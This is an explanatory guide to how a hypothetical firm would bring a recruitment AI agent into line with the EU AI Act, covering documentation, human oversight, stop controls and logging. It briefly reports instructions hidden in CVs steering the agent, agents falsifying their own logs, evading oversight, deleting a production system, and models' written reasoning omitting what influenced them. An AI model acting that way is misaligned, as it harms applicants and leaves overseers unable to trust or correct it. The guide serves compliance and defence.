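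These limits would stop the email to the outside address but not the false ranking, because the agent has permission to rank candidates. Kim and colleagues' survey of attacks, cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm within their permitted scope. B therefore needs other measures, such as discarding text that a human reader could not see. It should also test the agent with several hundred CVs containing planted instructions and record how often those instructions change a CV's rank.

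In its February 2026 guidance on agents, the Spanish data protection authority gives the rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. B's agent combines all three if it rejects applicants by itself, which is a strong argument for having a person approve rejections.

Under Article 42(3), a system that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. But Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent supplied purely as a web service may fall outside that Act, so B cannot count on this.

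### What B can and cannot know about A's model

Much of the evidence so far concerns the agent as a whole, which B can test as often as it likes. B can also replace A's model with a competitor's and compare the results. If the gap between men and women disappears, A's model was probably at least part of the cause.

B cannot inspect the model's weights or most of its training data. B may not know whether A trained the model on CVs similar to those in B's tests, and such training would make the test results look better than they should. B also cannot be sure that the model's written explanation of a ranking reflects how the model arrived at it. A does not have to share tests of how the model treats different groups.

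These gaps do not reduce B's responsibility. Nannini and colleagues point out that the provider must manage risks beyond the limitations that the model supplier discloses. B should ask A for known failures and relevant test results, and use its supply agreement to secure them. If A refuses, B should record the gap as a risk and test that area more heavily. If B cannot get enough evidence to judge a serious risk acceptable, it should choose another model or remove the function.

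### The technical documentation

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the file that B must complete before sale and keep up to date.

| Point in Annex IV | What B would include |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, connected systems, user interface and instructions for use |
| 2. Development | How B used A's model, design choices and trade-offs, data, oversight and security measures, planned changes, and signed and dated test reports |
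| 3. Operation and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures suit this agent |
| 5. Risk management | The Article 9 process and its results |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the agent's life |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied or, without them, how B met each requirement |
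| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How B will evaluate performance, including its monitoring plan |

The file lets an authority see B's choices. Under point 4, B has to justify its choice to compare shortlisting rates. Point 2 covers trade-offs, so B should explain that removing club memberships reduced bias but also hid some relevant voluntary work. The file must also include the failed first test, because the annex requires all test reports. Point 7 will require a lot of writing as long as there are no cited standards for Articles 9 to 15.

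### Quality management and accountability

In addition to the technical documentation for the agent, B needs a quality management system under Article 17, which governs how B works as a company. The article lists thirteen elements, including a compliance strategy, procedures for changing the agent and communication with authorities. B can scale the system to its size but must keep the rigour needed for compliance. B must also plan for security of supply, so it should decide in advance what to do if A withdraws the model.

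The last element is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for everything else on the list. For the bias test, B might make the head of data science responsible for running it, the product manager for fixing failures, and a board member for accepting the remaining risk. The framework should also specify who can block the launch if the product manager wants to go ahead despite a failed test. Article 17 does not require that person to be independent of the development team, but B would be wise to choose someone who is.

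The European standard on quality management, EN 18286, gives this more structure. Nannini and colleagues describe the draft that completed its public consultation in January 2026, so details of the published version may differ. The draft requires a provider to identify every legal requirement that applies to each of its systems and choose how to meet it. It also covers monitoring after sale and lets companies in regulated sectors build on their existing quality systems.

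Another difference, according to Nannini and colleagues, is that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the European standard deals with risks to people outside it. A company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to protect its reputation and still give too little attention to rejected applicants.

### Three checks, a signature and a public entry

The formal assessment in Annex VI is short. B must:

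1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the agent meets Articles 8 to 15
3. verify that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation

In the second check, B might find that nobody tested the agent on applicants with disabilities. In the third, it might find that developers changed the agent's instructions after the last bias test, so the file describes a slightly different product. B would have to correct either problem before going further.

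Annex VI does not require a separate assessment report or new tests at this stage. B should still write a report, because an authority can later require B to demonstrate conformity. B must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the agent goes on the market.

B then draws up the declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the agent, state that it is issued under B's sole responsibility, list any harmonised standards or common specifications used, and give the name and function of the signatory. Because the agent processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the agent complies with EU data-protection law. The signatory therefore needs advice from B's data-protection staff as well as its engineers.

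Finally, B affixes the CE marking and registers the agent in the EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, the information the agent uses, its basic operating logic, the countries where B has made it available, the declaration and the instructions for use. Recruitment is not one of the restricted areas, so applicants and journalists should be able to look up the accuracy B declares. The entry does not include the technical documentation, and the instructions have to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the results of B's bias test may stay private.

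### Which employers must assess fundamental rights

B's risk management covers the agent wherever customers use it as intended or in foreseeable ways. Article 27 separately requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which covers only the employer's own use. Most private employers do not have to carry one out for recruitment.

| Employer using B's agent | Assessment under Article 27? |
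|---|---|
| Public hospital or city council | Yes, as a body governed by public law |
| Private hospital that provides public healthcare | Probably, as a private entity providing public services |
| Supermarket chain or accountancy firm | No |
| Bank | Not for recruitment, though it owes one for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness |

The private hospital is the least certain case, because hiring nurses is not itself a public service. However, Article 27 refers to the type of organisation and does not limit the duty to systems used to deliver public services.

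Before first using the agent, the public hospital must describe how the agent fits into its hiring process, how long and how often it will use the agent, and which groups the agent is likely to affect. It must also identify specific harms, explain how staff will oversee the agent, and plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. A hospital that recruits many nurses from abroad might find that the agent undervalues foreign qualifications, which B's general tests could easily miss.

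The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the agent and include a summary of the findings. In similar cases, it can rely on an existing assessment by B. Since the 2026 amendments, it can also reuse or refer to parts of its own data-protection impact assessment. The supermarket may also have to carry out a data-protection impact assessment under the GDPR, but it does not have to assess other fundamental rights the way the hospital does.

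### Attempts to turn the articles into tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is one of the more detailed attempts to turn the legal requirements into checks. It groups the Act's duties under eleven headings, breaks each into smaller requirements, and assigns methods to each requirement, drawing on technical standards, an audit manual, the GDPR and research papers.

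They distinguish controls, which examine procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. They also record whether each method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For B's agent, one control would be to check that someone has assigned responsibility for each stage of development. Relevant tests include looking for groups missing from the data, applying fairness metrics to protected groups, and having specialists attack the agent.

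Of the 66 methods in the mapping, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. B could use the mapping to check that it has not forgotten a requirement, but would still have to choose its own fairness metric and threshold. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reusable reference and do not claim that it is exhaustive. They tried it on a system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. That system does not rank people or email them, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the methods would work for B.

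Nannini and colleagues offer a sequence of compliance steps for agents, from defining the system to mapping the other laws that apply. But they report that researchers have few validated tests of agent behaviour. Results are hard to reproduce because tools and agents behave differently from one run to the next, especially when several agents work together. B can complete every step and still be unsure how well its tests predict what the agent will do for a new customer.

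### Is self-assessment too weak?

The obvious objection to internal control is that B profits from a favourable result. B chooses the measure, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. No one outside the company has to see the file before the agent starts rejecting applicants. Applicants do not choose the software and cannot easily tell whether it treated them unfairly, so market pressure is unlikely to correct a poor assessment.

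The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Companies may do more than they publish, and most of these products were probably not high-risk under the Act. Still, the findings give little reason to expect providers to test thoroughly without outside pressure.

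There are practical reasons for letting B assess itself. The legislators explain in Recital 125 that they limited outside assessment, at least initially, because professional certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind. B also knows its agent better than an outside assessor would and can repeat its tests with every new version. Requiring outside approval could delay improvements, including fixes for bias, if there were too few qualified assessors.

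B also faces consequences if it assesses the agent badly. A named person signs the declaration, and authorities can later check the file and the agent's logs, and can stop sales. These powers deter careless assessments only if authorities use them often enough for providers to expect a check.

An outside assessor would remove much of the conflict of interest, but would still have no pass mark to apply. Without a standard for bias in recruitment, two notified bodies could disagree about whether a gap of 1.4 points is acceptable, just as two providers could. Standards for measuring bias, along with a duty to publish results for each group, would probably improve B's assessment more than having an outsider approve its present file. Outside assessment would become more valuable once assessors had a common measure.

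Providers of recruitment systems currently use internal control, but Article 43(6) still allows the Commission to require full or partial assessment by a notified body, as Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act shows. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control works, it will need authorities to open a reasonable number of files and repeat some of the tests, because nearly all providers will report success in their own declarations.

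## The recruitment agent: human oversight

B's redesigned recruitment agent still shortlists slightly fewer women than equally qualified men, and can still misread an unusual CV or follow instructions hidden in one. Article 14 requires B to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

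B needed 4,000 pairs of applications to measure a gap of 1.4 percentage points. A recruiter who looks at one application at a time will not notice a gap that small. A human reviewer therefore adds to B's risk management under Article 9 but cannot replace it.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It prescribes a specific arrangement only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

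### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that B must give the people who oversee the agent, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify features or tests, so B has to choose them.

Overseers must understand what the agent can and cannot do, and be able to spot malfunctions. B could list known weaknesses on the recruiters' screen, show how far each application has got, and raise an alert when the rejection rate jumps. To test this, B could ask 20 recruiters to watch a simulated run in which the agent stops reading attached certificates. If 18 notice within five minutes, the display works reasonably well, but if only six do, B has to improve the display or the training.

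Overseers must also remain aware that they may rely too much on the agent, a tendency known as automation bias. A warning on the screen might meet the literal requirement, but a recruiter who reads it and still accepts every ranking is not overseeing the agent effectively. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a better check in its non-binding guide to human oversight. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer sees whether its staff catch them. AESIA wants this mode used only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

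Suppose 20 recruiters each review 50 applications, five of which contain a planted error, such as a lapsed nursing licence that the agent has overlooked. They catch 58 of the 100 errors and wrongly change 27 of the 900 sound recommendations. B then repeats the test with new recruiters and applications, but hides the agent's ranking until each recruiter has noted a first opinion. This group catches 81 errors and wrongly changes 36 sound recommendations. B should report both the errors caught and the sound recommendations wrongly changed, because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but also reject all the sound recommendations.

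Recruiters need to know what a ranking is based on and how precise it is to interpret it correctly. B could show a score for each job criterion next to the passage in the application that supports it. AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as two more years of experience in intensive care. B could then test how recruiters treat small differences. If an application moves by up to five places when the agent ranks it again, recruiters should treat 10th and 12th place as a tie, and B can count how many do.

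Recruiters must also be able to disregard the agent, overrule it or reverse its output. They need to be able to move candidates up or down and to handle an application entirely by hand. B should test whether these corrections last. If a recruiter moves a nurse from 80th to 5th place and the agent recalculates the list overnight, the nurse may be back in 80th place by morning. A good result would be that 200 out of 200 corrections survive recalculation and appear correctly in the emails and the calendar. B should also check that overruling the agent is not much more work than agreeing with it, because busy recruiters will be tempted to accept a ranking if accepting it takes one click and changing it requires a written justification.

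Finally, overseers must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the agent with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The button is easy to build, but B also has to work out what a safe state is when the agent is stopped partway through a task, such as after writing to half the applicants.

### Experiments with human reviewers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to B's case. It comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, and involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, which stood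 in for a loan.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI received neither. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of these AIs or with none. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, and told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

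Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow AI advice, rather than automation bias. A biased agent can evidently influence who gets hired even if recruiters often ignore it. Teaching recruiters to distrust the agent would not solve the problem, because they might then overrule a fair ranking to suit their own preferences.

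Participants were much more compliant in a US experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people assessed equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI models that showed racial preferences. Without AI or with a neutral model, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias.

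The difference between the experiments may be partly due to the candidates. Participants who see two equally good candidates have little reason to disagree with the AI, and recruiters often face this choice at the bottom of a shortlist. Neither experiment involved an agent that also writes to applicants and books interviews, and five minutes of arithmetic only roughly resembles a job. Still, B should not assume that a recruiter's approval removes bias from a ranking.

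### What the hospital must do

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of measures: those that B builds into the agent, and those that B identifies for the deployer to carry out. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, explains that providers supply the basic oversight tools and deployers assign suitable people to use them. For the recruitment agent, the work might divide like this:

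| Part of oversight | Firm B | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Builds the approval screen and blocks unapproved rejections | Gives recruiters enough time to review applications |
| Training | Explains the agent's limits and supplies the forced-error mode | Trains its staff and tests whether they catch errors |
| Overruling | Makes sure that corrections last | Authorises named people to make them |
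| Stopping | Builds the control and defines the safe state | Decides who may use it and keeps a manual process ready |
| Monitoring | Specifies what to watch for and supplies alerts | Watches the agent and reports problems |

The duties in the hospital's column come mainly from the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A competent overseer for nursing posts, for instance, needs to know which foreign qualifications the hospital can accept. An overseer with authority can overrule a ranking without approval from the manager who bought the agent to save time.

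Giving recruiters formal authority to overrule the agent may not be enough. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted better guidance on when to overrule the AI. The hospital should therefore tell recruiters in writing that it expects them to correct the agent, and give examples of when they should.

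*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone can judge a nurse's application or has time to do so. Training results, a written statement of reviewers' powers and hours set aside for reviews would be better evidence.

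Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the agent. If the hospital has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform B and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. Someone at the hospital needs the power to suspend use quickly, and the hospital must be able to recruit nurses without the agent while it is suspended.

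AESIA lets the deployer decide how much the agent may do by itself, while the provider supplies the technical means. B should limit the deployer's choice. If B's risk assessment assumes that a person approves every rejection, B should not offer a setting that turns approval off.

### Which actions to approve

Suppose 500 people apply to the hospital, and the agent takes 12 actions for each. If a recruiter has to approve every action, they give 6,000 approvals. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 33 hours, most of it spent allowing the agent to read files.

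In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) doubt that people can review so many requests meaningfully. They also point out that a series of harmless steps can add up to a violation. For example, reading one applicant's medical certificate and emailing another applicant may each be fine, but the agent could copy details from the certificate into the email. They want software to check the whole sequence of actions, ask for approval only when necessary, and show the reviewer what led up to the request.

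The hospital can choose which actions need approval by asking whether anyone can undo them and how much they affect the applicant.

| Action | Number | Can anyone undo it? | Effect on the applicant | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and extracting qualifications | 3,500 | It changes nothing | Indirect | Sample checks |
| Saving notes and updating records | 1,000 | Yes | Small | Sample checks |
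| Acknowledging the application | 500 | No | Small | Fixed template |
| Ranking the applicant | 500 | Yes, until someone acts on it | Large | Approval |
| Sending a rejection or an interview invitation | 500 | No | Large | Approval |

This leaves 1,000 approvals, which take about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. If the hospital considered only reversibility, it would also have 1,000 approvals, but recruiters would check acknowledgements instead of rankings.

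However, twenty seconds is too short to judge a nurse's application. A recruiter could instead review the ranking and the proposed message together for three minutes per applicant. This would take 25 hours, only a quarter less than approving every action, but the recruiter would have more than the 40 seconds that approving every action allows for the decision about each applicant. Reviewing only the agent's 60 proposed invitations would take three hours, but then nobody would see the applicants whom the agent had wrongly rejected.

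Actions the agent takes without approval still need some checks, because a misread certificate can distort a ranking. If the agent misreads 10 of the 500 applications, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

The hospital could also let the agent act alone while a recruiter watches and can stop it. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk systems, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. The agent may also act faster than the recruiter can respond. If it sends a rejection every ten seconds and the recruiter needs five minutes to notice a fault, 30 people will already have received an email. B could hold outgoing messages for a day so that recruiters can cancel a faulty batch. That would make monitoring a reasonable choice for acknowledgements, but a recruiter who skims 440 waiting rejections is unlikely to find the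 unfair ones.

For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. In its own, less strict example, an official reviews each amount of family aid that a system proposes, but not every step of the calculation. Approving selected actions is consistent with that example and with the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement in which the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers call for stronger testing and oversight of AI deployments that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

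### Stopping the agent halfway

Suppose a recruiter notices that the agent is rejecting nurses who trained abroad, and presses stop. By then, the agent has sent 180 rejections, reserved eight interview slots without inviting anyone to them, and marked 15 people as rejected in the database without telling them. Stopping the agent prevents further rejections but does not undo these actions.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward, although agents may take irreversible actions and may have no clear safe state to return to. Among recent failures, they mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which they say deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Stopping an agent after such a deletion does not restore what it deleted.

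B can define a safe state for its recruitment agent if it plans for one. After a stop, the agent and the software around it should:

- send nothing more, including messages already waiting in the outbox
- complete or cancel linked steps, so that no interview slot stays reserved without an invitation
- list what the agent has done, what it has left unfinished and whom this affects
- wait for a person to restart the agent, and then avoid repeating completed actions

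B can make this easier by putting irreversible steps last. If the agent reserves a slot and prepares the invitation before sending anything, the software can still undo everything up to that point. It cannot take back the 180 rejections, so the hospital needs someone to review those cases and write to the people affected.

The stop button should also work without the model's cooperation. In *Recital 73*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, the legislators say that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override and respond to the human operator. Nannini and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. B should therefore make the button cut off the agent's access to email, calendars and records, rather than just tell the model to stop.

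However, cutting off access immediately can leave a booking half finished. AESIA wants a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for restoring the process, while the Act requires the system to halt in a safe state. B could meet both demands with two controls. One would pause the agent while separate software tidies up linked steps, and the other would cut off all access in an emergency and leave staff to tidy up.

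To test these controls, B could stop simulated runs at 200 random moments. Each time, the agent should send no messages after the stop, the list of unfinished work should be complete, and no action should be repeated after a restart. Even with no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati also object more broadly that Article 14 assumes people can understand what a system is doing and can halt or reverse it, which may be impossible when an agent acts at superhuman speed. They add that the article treats oversight mainly as human attention, although controlling an agent depends on technical infrastructure such as automated logging and anomaly detection. The wording of Article 14(4) partly supports them, since it refers to interpreting and overriding a system's "output",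 which fits a single credit score better than a chain of 12 actions in which an early mistake affects every later action.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the existing framework. They read "varying levels of autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system as covering even fully autonomous agents, and think the framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, although applying it in practice needs further analysis. Article 14(3) supports this view because it requires "commensurate" oversight measures, which must become stricter as autonomy increases. The article also expressly includes measures built into the system, so B can count access limits, alerts and delayed messages as oversight measures.

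The flexible reading is legally convincing. If an action has no safe stopping point, an authority could find that monitoring alone is not commensurate with the risk and that B must require approval or remove the function. But the critics are right that this gives B little practical help, because B cannot tell from the word "commensurate" whether the hospital should review 60 applications or all 500.

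The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and could provide some of that detail. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how providers can meet the oversight requirements for autonomous agents. The European Commission also plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. Until such guidance is available, B will have to justify its choices with its own test results.

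### What the evidence should contain

It is easy to document oversight without measuring whether it works. Buscemi and colleagues list seven ways to verify human agency and oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. They classify all seven as controls rather than tests, so an agent could pass every check even if its operators never noticed a mistake.

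B's technical documentation should therefore include results from tests with people. It should describe who took part, how long they spent on each application, how many planted errors they caught and how many sound recommendations they wrongly changed. The tests should use a realistic workload, since a recruiter who catches most errors in the first 50 applications may miss many more after 400. B should also include the results of its stop tests and state in the instructions how much review time its findings depend on. If B tested three-minute reviews and the hospital allows 20 seconds, B's results don't show that the hospital's oversight is effective.

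The hospital needs evidence from its own use of the agent. The share of rankings that recruiters change is hard to interpret by itself. If they change only 1%, the agent may be very accurate, or the recruiters may be approving rankings without checking them. Review times and regular forced-error exercises would help distinguish the two. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

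The hospital could also run a small experiment with the same basic design. Some recruiters would assess a set of past applications with the agent, and others would assess the same applications without it. If the recruiters using the agent rejected qualified nurses from abroad more often, the hospital would know that its oversight was not correcting the agent's bias, even if a recruiter had approved every decision.

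## The recruitment agent: logs and disclosure

The hospital's experiment would show whether its recruiters tend to miss unfair rejections, but not why any particular applicant was rejected. Suppose Inês Costa, a nurse who trained in Portugal, applies for a post in intensive care. B's agent ranks her 312th of 500 applicants, a recruiter approves the rejection, and the agent emails her. To find out whether the rejection was a mistake, someone must be able to look up what the agent did with her application.

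### What the agent has to record

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs) over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes. For B's agent, these might include:

| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Events B might record |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the agent may present a risk, or a substantial modification | A sudden rise in rejections, a new model version, a change to the hospital's criteria |
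| Supporting B's monitoring after sale | Failed tool calls, unreadable documents, rankings that recruiters correct |
| Letting the hospital monitor the agent in use | Approvals, overrides, messages sent, uses of the stop button |

Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not prescribe a file format, a set of fields or a level of detail. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act includes minimum logging requirements for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. B has no such list for recruitment, so it could record every word the model reads and writes or a single line per tool call, and argue in either case that it complies.

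*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* uses an invented hiring process as an example. The paper argues that technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from confusion about who should decide or check. It proposes that logs also cover changes of authority, oversight checkpoints and who owns the final decision.

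Article 12 may not require all of this. The legislators required biometric systems to record who verified each result, but they did not require the same of recruitment systems. B should still log the approvals, because the hospital can hardly monitor an agent that relies on human approval if nobody records them.

### A record for one applicant

A useful record of Costa's rejection could look like this:

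| Field | Entry for application 0417 | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:02:11 to 10:02:49 | When did the agent assess her? |
| Model and configuration | Agent 3.2, A's model of 9 January 2028, hospital settings no. 12 | Was this the version B had assessed? |
| Input reference | Codes and digital fingerprints for one CV and two certificates | Which documents did the agent read, and has anyone changed them since? |
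| Tools called | Document reader, nursing register, scoring program, message drafter | What did the agent do? |
| Data retrieved | Valid licence; one year in intensive care; four years in a "UCI", not classified | What information did it use? |
| Rule applied | Criterion 4: at least three years in intensive care; 3 of 20 points | What counted against her? |
| Output | 50 of 100 points, rank 312, draft rejection | What did the agent recommend? |
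| Human action | Recruiter R-14 opened the case at 15:20:05 and approved the rejection at 15:20:19 | Did anyone review it, and for how long? |
| Final effect | Rejection emailed at 15:21:02 | What happened to her? |

This record points to a mistake. UCI is the Portuguese abbreviation for an intensive care unit, so Costa has five years of relevant experience rather than one. With full marks on criterion 4, she would have scored 67. If the lowest-scoring applicant the hospital invited had 64 points, the error is probably why she didn't get an interview.

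It also suggests why nobody caught the error. R-14 spent 14 seconds on the case, whereas B's oversight tests assumed three minutes.

### What a list of tool calls cannot show

Suppose B had instead recorded only the tool calls, their times and the agent's permission to make them. The hospital could still establish that the agent read some documents, queried the nursing register, scored the application and sent an email, but not which criterion counted against Costa, which version of the agent scored her, or whether anyone reviewed the rejection.

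Running her application through the agent again would not reliably fill these gaps. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent can take different steps each time it performs the same task. B may also have changed the model in the meantime.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a general test for whether such records can support a yes-or-no finding about a particular event, such as whether a person could have intervened. Janssen argues that the record must classify events in legally relevant terms, for example by marking a document as health data. It must also capture the relation on which the finding depends, such as where a piece of information came from or whether someone's authority was valid at the time.

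Janssen works through four questions, which could arise for B's agent as follows:

| Question | What the tool calls show | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the hospital's systems? | The agent sent an email | Whether the email contained health data and went to an outside address |
| Could a person have intervened? | The agent drafted the email and later sent it | Who had the power to stop it, and how long they had |
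| Did one applicant's information reach another applicant? | The agent read one file and then wrote to someone else | The source of each part of the email |
| Was the recruiter's authority valid? | The agent had permission to send | What the recruiter could approve at that moment, and whether anyone had withdrawn that power |

Even the nine-field record fails part of this test. It identifies R-14 as the person who approved the rejection but doesn't show whether R-14 was allowed to overrule the agent. B could add each recruiter's permissions at the time of approval and mark the source of the information in each message. Surapani and colleagues go further and want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a person, check it against what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

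Janssen's central claim is hard to dispute, partly because it is close to true by definition. Janssen defines a bare log as one without legal classifications or relations, so it cannot be used to answer questions that depend on them. The claim's practical importance depends on how many companies keep logs that bare, and Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if existing records already contain the missing information. In a planned experiment, three groups of experts will judge the same cases. The first will get bare logs, the second will also see where the information came from, and the third will get records with legal classifications and relations. If the first group does as well as the third, the criterion is false or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported any results.

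Investigators can also use records outside the log. The hospital's staff database may show what R-14 was allowed to do, and Costa's CV shows what UCI meant. The criterion is more useful when applied to all these records together. B then does not have to copy everything into the log, as long as the records share identifiers and accurate times. But the other records must keep their history. If the staff database holds only current permissions, nobody can later check what R-14 was allowed to do on 14 March.

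The criterion does not cover whether the agent discriminated against Costa, which may be what she most wants to know. Janssen excludes fairness and non-discrimination because they concern patterns across many decisions. Costa's record can reveal a misread abbreviation, but the hospital would have to compare many records to learn whether the agent disadvantages foreign-trained nurses.

A record that meets the criterion can still be false. Tamper-evident storage reveals later changes, but it does not help if the original entry was wrong. Because an agent may falsify its own records, as some of OpenAI's test agents did, B should have separate software write the log to storage that the agent cannot change. A log is good evidence only if it contains the information needed to answer a particular question and an outsider has reason to trust it.

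### The model's written reasons

B could also log the reasoning the model writes before it scores an application, but this text does not prove why the agent acted as it did.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a particular answer was correct. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the questions had little to do with recruitment. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but B cannot tell from the written reasoning alone whether its own model does.

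In Costa's case, the model might write that she lacks experience when the name of her Portuguese university also lowered her score. B could check this with pairs of applications that differ only in the university. If the scores consistently differ, the written reason was incomplete or wrong.

Each criterion's effect on the total is easier to verify because the model scores the criteria separately and ordinary software adds up the points. The record shows that Costa lost 17 points on criterion 4, but not why the model gave her only 3. B should store the model's stated reasoning in a separate field, labelled as the model's own explanation, and treat it as a starting point for checks.

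### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The Act sets very different periods for logs and for documentation:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated logs | B and the hospital, each for the logs under its control | A period appropriate to the agent's purpose, and at least six months |
| Technical documentation, quality management documentation, declaration of conformity | B | Ten years after the agent goes on the market |

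Articles 19 and 26(6) set the periods for logs, and Article 18 sets the ten years for documentation. An authority that opened B's file in 2034 could still see how B had tested the agent, but the record of Costa's rejection might have been deleted long before. Article 18 also requires member states to set rules on keeping the documentation available if B goes bankrupt or closes.

If the agent runs on B's servers, B probably controls most of its logs. The hospital controls its own email and calendar records, which may not count as the agent's logs. A may keep records of requests to its model, but Article 19 does not require it to.

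The hospital could therefore lose access to important evidence when its contract with B ends, so it should negotiate a right to export the logs. Article 13 requires B's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities can obtain them from B by a reasoned request under Article 21.

Six months may be too short a time to keep recruitment logs. A rejected applicant in Germany generally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, but an applicant in France has five years to sue. Under EU equality law, once the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, which would be difficult if it had already deleted its records.

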